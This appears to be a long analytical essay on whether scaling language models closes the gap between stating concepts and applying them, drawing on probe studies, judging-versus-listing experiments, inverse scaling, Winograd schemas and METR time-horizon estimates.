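If scale alone can eliminate comprehension failures, larger models trained on more data should close the gap between knowing a concept and applying it, even when the training method and reasoning effort stay the same. Most comparisons between releases can't show what size contributed because size, training and reasoning changed together.

Comparing models from different developers doesn't test whether scale alone closes the gap. In the potemkin study, DeepSeek-V3 had nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama-3.3 but the same classification and editing rates. Size may have made no difference, or some other difference between the models may have cancelled its effect.

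A family of open models makes a better test of scale, because the developer has published several sizes trained in much the same way. A tester can give them all the same prompts and switch reasoning off. But the sizes often learn from about the same text, so the comparison mostly tests parameter count rather than data. Developers also train some small models by distillation, so the training method may differ too.

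Suppose a small model knows 60% of the concepts on a test and applies 40% correctly. The table shows three possible results for a larger model from the same family.

| Outcome | Larger model knows | Larger model applies | Gap, small to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve and the gap closes | 95% | 94% | 20 points to 1 |
| Both improve and the gap stays | 80% | 60% | 20 points to 20 |
| Application gets worse | 80% | 30% | 20 points to 50 |

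Only the first outcome supports the claim. But models can improve even if the gap stays at 20 points. If the models never apply a concept they don't know, the smaller model misapplies 20 of every 60 concepts it knows (33%) and the larger one misapplies 20 of every 80 (25%). A potemkin rate would show that improvement, but the difference between two averages doesn't.

### Correct answers inside the network

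A language model converts a question into lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it answers. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick the correct option from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, they treat the model as having the knowledge, even if the model answers incorrectly. The gap is the probe's accuracy minus the model's.

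Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 were tested on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions. The probe's accuracy for the largest model is calculated from the published gap.

| Model | Probe | Model's own answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | 56.5% | 22.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.8% | 71.6% | 14.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.1% | 79.5% | 9.6 points |

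Park and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough to remove the gap, but their results support only the weaker conclusion that 32 billion parameters are not enough. The gap fell by about four points with each doubling in size, and if that continued, it would reach zero at about 160 billion parameters. If it instead shrank by the same proportion with each doubling, about five points would remain at that size, and it would never quite disappear. Data from three models is not enough to tell which trend the gap follows.

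It is also uncertain how much of the gap is unused knowledge, because the probe learned from labelled questions in the same benchmark, an advantage the model didn't have. In BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the correct answer to about half of the questions is that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option 13–27% of the time and the probe 38–51%. The probe may have found knowledge that the model failed to use, or it may have learned that this option is often right. Giving the model the same labelled examples in its prompt would be a useful check.

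The gap also depends heavily on the subject. On a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B chose the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the probe. On science and mathematics exam questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B beat the model by 0.2 points. The 9.6-point gap that remains at 32 billion parameters therefore concerns questions that invite a popular wrong answer, and it can't be generalized to all application of knowledge.

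### Judging words and listing them

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same rule. Each of the 240 questions gave the model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In the judging task, the model judged whether each word satisfied the rule. In the listing task, it wrote out all the words that did. It answered both without intermediate steps.

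Each list gets an F1 score, which is twice the number of correct words divided by the number of words listed plus the number that should have been listed. If five words qualify and the model lists four, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. Judging is scored the same way, and the gap is the judging score minus the listing score. The last column below gives the gap for a second version of the test, which uses whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3".

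| Model | Judging words | Listing words | Gap, words | Gap, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

With words, larger models were better at both judging and listing, but the gap between the two mostly remained. A newer generation didn't help either, since Qwen3-14B had a gap of 0.30. With numbers, the gap narrowed by 0.09 from the 7B model to the 72B model, both of which judged perfectly. At that rate, closing the rest would take more than two further tenfold increases in size.

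Judging is also a use of the rule, so this gap is between two uses of it. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to the potemkin pattern of a correct definition followed by misuse. They asked the models to write the rule as a short Python function, and the 3B, 7B and 14B models all scored at least 0.98. Compared with its score for writing the function, the 3B model scored 0.74 lower at listing and 0.40 lower at judging, while the 14B model scored 0.52 and 0.24 lower. By this measure, scale narrows the gap between stating a rule and using it. However, the 72B model hardly improved on the 14B model at either task, so the progress may have levelled off. The prompt also contained the rule, so the models only had to restate it in code, which is easier than recalling a definition.

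Some of the listing failures had little to do with the rule. In the 3B model's lists, 42% of the entries weren't among the 15 words it had been shown, compared with 1% for the 14B model. When the researchers replaced the free list with a form with a box for every word, under otherwise similar settings, the 14B model's score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its 0.76 for judging.

The same study includes a harder task based on 164 programming problems. In the judging half, the model decided whether a program did what its description required. In the other half, it wrote tests from the description, and the researchers ran programs known to be correct or faulty through them. The gap showed no steady trend with model size, at 0.28 for the 3B model, 0.54 for 7B, 0.30 for 14B and 0.31 for 72B. The 72B model scored 0.90 at judging, but its tests accepted only 42% of the correct programs.

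The usual fault in the tests was a wrong expected output for a sensible input. When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs in the 14B model's tests with those of a correct program, the repaired tests still caught about 95% of faulty programs, so the model had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the outputs. That looks more like a calculation slip than a misused concept, which makes the programming task weaker evidence about comprehension than its large gap suggests.

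Two commercial models did better on the simple tasks with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.26 with words and 0.04 with numbers, and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of 0.08 and 0.14. Their tests still accepted only 36% and 44% of the correct programs. Neither developer discloses its model's size, so these results can't show whether scale narrowed the gaps.

### What reasoning adds

Chen and colleagues then let the same two models reason before answering, at a low effort setting.

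| Gap | GPT-5.1, reasoning off | GPT-5.1, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing words | 0.259 | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Writing program tests | 0.309 | 0.441 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap in listing words nearly disappeared, probably because the model checked the words one at a time before writing its list, which turns listing into judging. Reasoning offers no equally simple route with programs, because no single short rule gives the right output for every program. With programs, reasoning helped Opus 4.8 considerably but didn't help GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's gap seemed to grow, but this could be due to chance, since the comparison used only 80 problems.

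Newer models still depend on intermediate steps for some tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the Petri-net puzzles. If a gap disappears in a reasoning model, that is therefore not evidence that size closed it.

A tester could also hold reasoning effort constant by having small and large models all reason at length, which would be closer to how people now use them for difficult questions. Neither gap study did this across a family of sizes, so the evidence against the scale claim comes mainly from models that had to answer at once.

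### When larger models did worse

There is precedent for application getting worse as models grow. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models performed worse. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. The training computation of the models they tested varied by a factor of about 100,000. To rule out faulty answer keys, they had people check a sample from each winning task, and these checkers agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

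One winning task, Redefine, resembles a comprehension test. The prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as by setting π to 462, and then asks a question that depends on the new meaning. Larger models were more likely to use the old meaning. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more heavily on what they learned in training, even when it conflicts with the prompt. Another task required the model to conclude that a claim P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false". They suspect that larger models did worse on this task because they had become better at imitating the faulty logic in their training text.

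Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had already tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still got worse on four tasks, including Redefine, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one.

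Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. Some of the contest questions, for example, were ordinary questions with "not" inserted. A small model can only perform at chance. A medium-sized one may be able to answer the ordinary question but fail to account for the "not", so it scores below chance. A large one can account for the "not", and its accuracy rises again.

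The recovery was often incomplete. Wei and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model frequently did no better than the smallest, and even the best result on the "not" questions was near chance. The prompt could matter more than size. PaLM models of every size answered the "if P then Q" questions almost perfectly when given one worked example that spelled out the reasoning. On Redefine, one example without reasoning stopped performance from declining with size but didn't make it improve.

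McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite reversal on a task that tested whether models would ignore an instruction hidden in later text. Performance improved with scale and then got worse. Reversals are therefore a reason to distrust extrapolation in general, even when it predicts success. These experiments are also old, and most of the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results can't establish that current models have the same weaknesses.

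### Size and grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, asked whether size explains differences between models and people in judging grammar. In 2023, they had Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 judge each of 40 sentences ten times. ChatGPT-4 got 80% right overall, compared with 76% for the 80 people who had judged the same sentences. But it was less accurate than people on ungrammatical sentences, and it changed its answer between repetitions more often (12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6%). Dentella and colleagues conclude that scaling alone could fix these weaknesses but probably won't.

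The experiment provides only weak evidence about scale because it compares three commercial products that differed in much more than size. OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count, so the researchers used an outside estimate of 1.5 trillion. They also acknowledge that Bard and ChatGPT-4 may have already seen the test sentences.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected to an earlier study that asked models whether sentences were grammatical. They argued that this also tests a model's ability to articulate what it knows. When they instead compared the probabilities that models gave to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they found good agreement with human judgments. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that comparing probabilities replaces a judgment about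 one sentence with an easier choice between two, and so holds models to a different standard from people.

The disagreement is useful for tracking because each side's method measures one end of a gap. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) used both methods on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, with reasoning off. They checked which sentence the model rated as more probable, then asked it directly which was grammatical. Guessing gives 50% with either method. They also tested each model before and after its later training, which helps separate the effects of that training from those of size.

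The gaps below are calculated from the average scores reported for the largest model tested in each family. A negative gap means the model did better when asked directly.

| Model | Gap before later training | Gap after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 11.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.2 points | −6.2 points |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 9.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |

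In both model lines, the gap nearly vanished between generations of about the same size, even before later training, so more parameters can't explain much of the change. Better training data or more of it might, and since more data counts as scale, the comparison doesn't show whether scale alone closed the gap. It does show that a gap can close between generations, though the one in the word-listing task did not.

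Gemma 4's negative gap is partly a reason to interpret the measure cautiously. Later training lowered the model's score on the probability test from 85.6% to 76.1%, while its score when asked directly fell by only about two points. A gap can therefore shrink because the model's measured knowledge got worse.

### Arguments for and against a limit

One argument that scale alone may not close the gap is that models are trained to predict text. A model that has read thousands of explanations of the sunk cost fallacy can reproduce one without working out whether a particular person has committed it. McKenzie and colleagues argue more broadly that predicting human text differs from most of the tasks people give models, so better prediction doesn't guarantee better performance. If training on text rewards describing concepts more than applying them, scale alone could improve models' definitions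 faster than their ability to apply them.

Text contains uses of concepts as well as descriptions of them. For example, to predict the last word of a rhymed line, a model has to follow the rhyme. Developers also reward correct answers in later training, which should help models learn to use concepts. Such rewards are a good reason to expect fewer failures, but they don't support the claim that scale alone closes the gap, because they are a change in training method.

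Dentella and colleagues argue instead that models trained on text learn how words pattern together but not what they refer to. This argument applies better to some of the 32 potemkin concepts than to others. Whether "soft" rhymes with "out" depends on sound, which English spelling conveys badly. A payoff table, by contrast, contains everything needed to find a dominant strategy, so a model's failure there can't come from a lack of contact with the world.

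Another argument is that errors depend on how often words appear in the training text. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) asked six models to inflect invented words in four languages. Accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language, and therefore on how much text exists in it, than on how complex its grammar is. Chen and Jumelet's results fit this pattern. After later training, the largest model in each family averaged 94.5% on the probability test in the seven languages with the most text, but 62.5% in the 36 with the least. If the same is true of concepts, accuracy on rare ones such as accismus will lag behind accuracy on common ones such as analogy for a long time.

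However, rarity explains missing knowledge more obviously than misused knowledge. A model with little knowledge of a language has little to misapply, as Chen and Jumelet observe. Frequency would produce comprehension failures only if definitions of a concept were more common in the training text than correct uses of it. That is plausible for accismus, which reference books define but few people would think to name when they see it. Counting definitions and labelled examples in an open training set would test the idea, but none of these studies did so.

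The main argument against a limit is that earlier signs of one have often disappeared. Besides the reversals on PaLM, another example is a study by Dentella and others that found models were worse than people at understanding short statements. One item says that Mary kissed two people and asks whether Mary was kissed. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*. People who could reread the statements got 85% right, not the 90% originally reported, and both o1-mini and GPT-5 did better. Rakshit and colleagues also had people review 840 written answers from the original study. In 191 cases, at least 80% of the reviewers accepted an answer that the study had marked wrong, so part of the supposed limit came from the marking. Because o1-mini and GPT-5 are reasoning models, their success is evidence against a limit on language models in general,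 but it doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

The two gap studies test open model families only up to 72 billion parameters, and neither uses concepts like those in the potemkin benchmark. A more direct test would give the 32 definitions and their application questions to at least four sizes from one open family, with the largest well above 72 billion parameters. Each model would take the test once with reasoning off and once at a fixed, generous level of reasoning effort. If the potemkin rate fell steadily with size in both conditions, on the concepts that all the models could define, that would be good evidence for the scale claim. If it fell only with reasoning on, larger models would be making better use of intermediate steps, which would not show that size alone is enough.

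## What a falling or persistent failure rate implies

If successive models keep failing 12% of the questions on a fixed benchmark, they may have reached a limit. The same result can also come from faulty questions, a weak test setup, a skill that no developer has trained, or a concept that the models have but use unreliably. Four checks help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Do models from different developers fail the same items? | Do experts fail them? | Does more reasoning help? | Does targeted training carry over to new concepts? |
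|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions | Yes, often with the same answer | Yes | No | No, since there is nothing to learn |
| Weak test setup | Only models that the setup suits badly | No | Often, if the setup held it back | Only by teaching the answer format |
| A skill nobody trained | Yes, if every developer neglected it | No | A little | Yes |
| Unreliable use of a concept | Partly, and answers vary between repeats | No | Yes | Probably, if the model learns to check its answers |
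| A limit of the method | Yes | No | Little | No |

The first check is whether experts can answer the questions, since only faulty ones should defeat them. More reasoning reduces failures caused by either a weak test setup or unreliable use of a skill the model already has, and reading the saved answers usually shows which was the cause. An untrained skill is hard to tell apart from a real limit without trying the training, which takes the most resources of these checks. If training on some concepts reduces failures on others, there was no real limit, but a lack of improvement may only mean that the training was poor.

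When models from different developers fail the same questions, the overlap should be compared with what chance would produce. Two models that each fail 35 of 290 questions would share about four failures by chance, so an overlap of 20 suggests a common cause. Developers train on much of the same text and may all have neglected the same skill, so shared failures don't necessarily reflect a limit on what models can learn.

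Several explanations can hold at once, so it is better to apply the table to groups of similar failures than to the total. Huang and colleagues form these groups by having a language model describe how each answer went wrong, then clustering the questions and descriptions together. They also compare failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions that the tested model got right. For a group of haiku, this comparison might show that the fault lies in the questions, because the model fails only on poems containing words like "fire", which some people pronounce with one syllable and others with two.

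### A plateau taken apart

Suppose three successive models from one developer fail 35, 34 and 35 of the potemkin benchmark's 290 classification questions, about 12% each, and all three fail the same 25 questions in most repeated runs. The other failures change from model to model, so a fixed limit is a poor explanation for them.

The tester shuffles the 25 questions in with others and gives them to new experts, who reject seven of the labels. A limit on answer length had cut off the newest model's answers to two of the remaining 18 questions, and it gets both right once the tester raises the limit. It gets another four right when given more room to reason. It had already answered these four correctly in some repeats, which is consistent with having the ability but using it unreliably.

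Ten of the twelve remaining questions concern slant rhyme, haiku or sonnets, which all depend on how words sound. Models from two other developers fail nine of those ten. Either nobody has trained the models on sound, or this kind of model can't learn it well enough from text.

To find out, the tester takes an open model with the same weakness and trains it on limericks and alliteration. The tester then measures its failure rate on assonance, the repetition of vowel sounds, which the training left out. If that rate falls from 40% to 15%, the models lacked a skill that training can supply. If the model improves on limericks but still fails 40% of the assonance questions, a limit becomes more likely, though better exercises might still overcome it.

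Before that last experiment, only 12 of the 290 questions (4%) were still possible evidence of a limit. Reporting the whole 12% plateau as evidence of a limit would have overstated that share threefold.

### Explaining a fall

A falling failure rate may reflect broader ability, exposure to the test or a narrow correction. The cause determines how far the improvement extends beyond the benchmark.

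| Explanation | Published questions | New questions on the same concepts | Unfamiliar concepts | Where the gains are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader ability | Better | Better | Better | Spread over most concepts |
| Exposure to the test | Better | Little change | Little change | On published questions, whatever the concept |
| A narrow correction | Better on a few | Better only for the corrected concepts, if at all | No change | In one or two groups |

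A tester needs only the answers they already have to check the last column. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the failure rate fell from 28% to 20% (81 failures to 58), failures on the 90 game-theory questions fell from 22 to 4. Failures on the other 200 questions then fell only from 59 to 54, or from 29.5% to 27%, which gives a forecaster little reason to expect improvement on untested concepts.

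Even if the failure rate fell to zero, with good results in every column, researchers could still disagree about what the models understand, as they have before.

### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of machine understanding to replace the Turing test. Its questions, called Winograd schemas, come from pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. For example, one question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program that always picks the nearer noun will get exactly one of the two right. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by knowing which words tend to occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast".

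*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes AI systems' progress on the challenge. People answer about 95% of the questions correctly, and guessing gets 50%. In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. By November 2019, a language model with extra training on such questions had reached 90.1% on the standard set.

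Several of the test's creators co-wrote this history, and they didn't conclude that machines had acquired common sense. They cite work by Elazar and others that offers three explanations for the apparent progress: lenient scoring, clues left in the questions, and leakage from large training sets. Correcting for these significantly lowered the models' performance. Another group found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association favors the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees.

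Many models that chose the right noun couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice, which is the reverse of a potemkin. In both cases, researchers had assumed that a model with one ability would also have the other, because that is usually true of people.

Kocijan and colleagues consider the creators' basic mistake to be assuming that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do the same. They now doubt that any collection of small examples of one simple task can test common sense adequately. The potemkin benchmark has three kinds of task, but it also consists of small examples.

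Some people anticipated this. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire clever techniques for solving it but no progress on understanding. A year later, another researcher asked the creators whether success on the test alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

Anyone tracking comprehension failures could state in advance which result would change their mind, for instance a failure rate below 2% on unfamiliar concepts in two successive models. Otherwise, a sceptic can explain away every test a machine passes, an enthusiast can accept any passed test as evidence of comprehension, and no result can show either of them to be wrong.

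Part of the case against the 2019 systems also applies only to them. Kocijan and colleagues point out that Elazar's analysis covered models trained specially for the task, not later ones that succeed without that training.

### Reading exam scores

If a failure rate stays high on sound questions, in a good setup, with plenty of reasoning and after serious attempts at training, then exam scores would be weaker evidence of understanding in models than in people. An employer can expect someone who passed a game theory exam to recognise a dominant strategy on the job, because few people could pass while misunderstanding the idea. If models reliably pass such exams and still misuse the concepts, the employer can't expect the same of a model.

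Mancoridis and colleagues compare this with how researchers treated earlier programs. When a program classified X-rays well, nobody concluded that it understood vision. Its users expected it to do equally well on similar X-rays, and worried that it might do worse on images from a different machine. By the same reasoning, a model's exam score would justify expecting similar results only on similar questions.

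A benchmark score is still useful if it is read only as a prediction of how a model will do on similar questions. As Mancoridis and colleagues accept, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of another sample right too. That prediction follows from sampling and doesn't depend on whether the model understands the material. It may be all someone needs if they want the model to answer questions much like those in the exam.

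Most people want a model to do something other than answer exam questions, such as draft a contract or make a diagnosis, so the relevance of a benchmark score depends on how similar the exam is to that work. Human intuitions about similarity can mislead. Fodor discusses GPQA, a set of science questions whose designers compared experts with non-experts. The experts did about twice as well as the non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. The language models tested at the time scored about the same on both groups of questions, so needing more human expertise did not make a question harder for them.

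Fodor also cites language models that outdid human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. A follow-up study trained models on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order, and these models did slightly better still. They can't have been reading the abstracts as a neuroscientist would, so their success is a poor guide to whether they could design an experiment.

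Researchers could test how well exam scores predict the ability to apply concepts by giving several dozen models both an exam and a set of application tasks, then checking whether models with higher exam scores misuse fewer concepts. A strong relationship would make the exam a useful indicator even if nobody could say what the models understood. The relationship might not last, since training aimed at the exam could raise scores without reducing misuse. A company choosing a model for one job would do better to test it on a sample of that job.

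### Fifty steps

Persistent failures should matter most in long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step fails independently with probability f, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of success is then (1 − f)⁵⁰.

| Failure rate per step | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 1 in 70,000 |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.4% | 82% |

On these assumptions, a fall in the failure rate from 28% to 20% makes no practical difference to long tasks, while a fall from 2% to 1% raises the success rate from about a third to well over half. Someone who believed models misuse concepts at 20% of steps would predict that they can't do long tasks at all.

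Yet models do complete long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If a task of that length required using a concept every 15 minutes, it would have 48 steps, and each step could fail only about 1.4% of the time for half the runs to succeed.

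The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. But even a five-hour figure would conflict with a 20% failure rate, because a task of that length would have 20 steps and about 1% of runs would succeed.

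One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 misuses concepts much less often than 20% of the time. Nobody has published its potemkin rate, so this may be the whole explanation. Other explanations are possible, though, and have different implications for forecasts.

The model may catch its errors. If it made a mistake at 20% of steps but noticed and repaired 93% of them, only 1.4% of steps would still contain a mistake. Programming makes this easy because code that misuses a function often crashes with an error message showing where, while a bad slant rhyme produces no such message. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a program can score all of METR's tasks automatically and that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes.

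METR's update of November 2026 is consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker on work that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training could explain the same pattern, since developers can reward correct answers most easily when a program can check them.

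METR's tasks may also use different concepts from the potemkin benchmark. A model could be nearly perfect with loops and databases and still misuse accismus. In that case we could infer little about the potemkin rate from METR's horizons, or the reverse. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, dismissed a forecast about hour-long tasks because it failed even the test of circling the r's in "strawberry". That objection works only if the hour-long tasks depend on something like spelling.

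Finally, failures may cluster by concept. Suppose a model always misuses one concept in five and never misuses the others. It then has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing a 50-step task that draws on only three concepts, although it fails 20% of questions on average.

Real failures do cluster by task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. If every extra minute brought a fresh risk of error, the 30-minute tasks would be much harder.

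### Higher reliability

A 50% failure rate is too high for most uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, this is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. If the risk of failure were constant and independent at each step, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. The larger gap suggests that the model fails some short tasks while completing some very long ones.

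METR observes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures distort its time-horizon estimates. METR fits each model's results with a smooth curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. A few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had only improved.

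Persistent comprehension failures would have their clearest effect at reliability levels above those METR publishes. If a model misread 2% of tasks regardless of length, its 50% horizon could keep doubling and its 80% horizon would be only slightly shorter, but it would have no 99% horizon, because it wouldn't complete tasks of any length 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% ones. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Forecasters who predict unsupervised AI work from the growth of 50% horizons are therefore relying on an untested extrapolation.

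Models may fall short on the job for other reasons too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in those companies' own work than METR's benchmark implies, and that the gap is growing. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which relies on background knowledge and has no automatic scoring. We therefore can't tell from Naam's comparison how much of the shortfall comes from misused concepts.

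### Two views of understanding

Forecasters need only the error rate and the share of errors that go uncaught. Whether a model with a low error rate understands anything is a separate dispute that depends on how one defines understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a framework that distinguishes ability-based accounts, which require satisfactory behaviour, from model-based accounts, which require satisfactory internal representations.

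On an ability-based view, understanding slant rhyme means being able to recognise, produce and repair it reliably in new cases. Teachers judge students this way. Understanding also comes in degrees on this view, so a model that fails 2% of the time understands haiku better than one that fails 20% of the time, and the potemkin rate measures something close to understanding.

The Winograd schemas look like a counterexample, since systems passed the test and critics still denied that they understood. A defender can reply that those systems were reliable in only one narrow use, so they fell short by this standard too. That is a good reply, but it implies that a finite test can support a claim of understanding without ever fully establishing it, because concepts have no fixed list of uses.

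Others hold that behaviour can't establish understanding. The best-known argument for this is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules for matching symbols. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a program could produce perfect answers without understanding. His argument is meant to hold even if no question could reveal the lack of understanding, whereas new questions would expose a model that had only memorised an answer key.

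The usual objection is that people also have only behaviour to go on when they judge whether someone else understands. Searle's side can answer that other people have brains and lives like one's own, which makes the inference safer than it is for a program. But people who take this position can't cite a persistent failure rate as evidence that a model doesn't understand, as sceptics often do, because if perfect performance wouldn't show understanding, poor performance doesn't show much about it either.

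Model-based accounts offer a middle course because researchers can look inside a model. Keller and Eisenmann cite work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, arriving first at Texas and then at Austin. The same methods showed that models choose candidate rhymes before they begin a line of verse. A similar trace of GPT-4o's poem might reveal whether it was aiming to rhyme with "out" and failed, or was aiming at "frost" from the start. So far, these methods work only for some prompts, and people who agree about what a trace shows may still disagree about whether to call it understanding.

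Keller and Eisenmann think it premature to rule out understanding in language models, and they object in particular to concluding from failures on particular tasks that a model lacks an ability. One of their examples concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. GPT-3.5 could predict that a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" would mislead someone, but it made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. The psychologist who tried this concluded that language models probably lack theory of mind. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out that people can see into a transparent bag, so the model apparently had more trouble with how transparent bags work than with tracking beliefs.

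That warning against reading too much into a failure is sound, but it doesn't answer Searle, who assumes a system that never fails.
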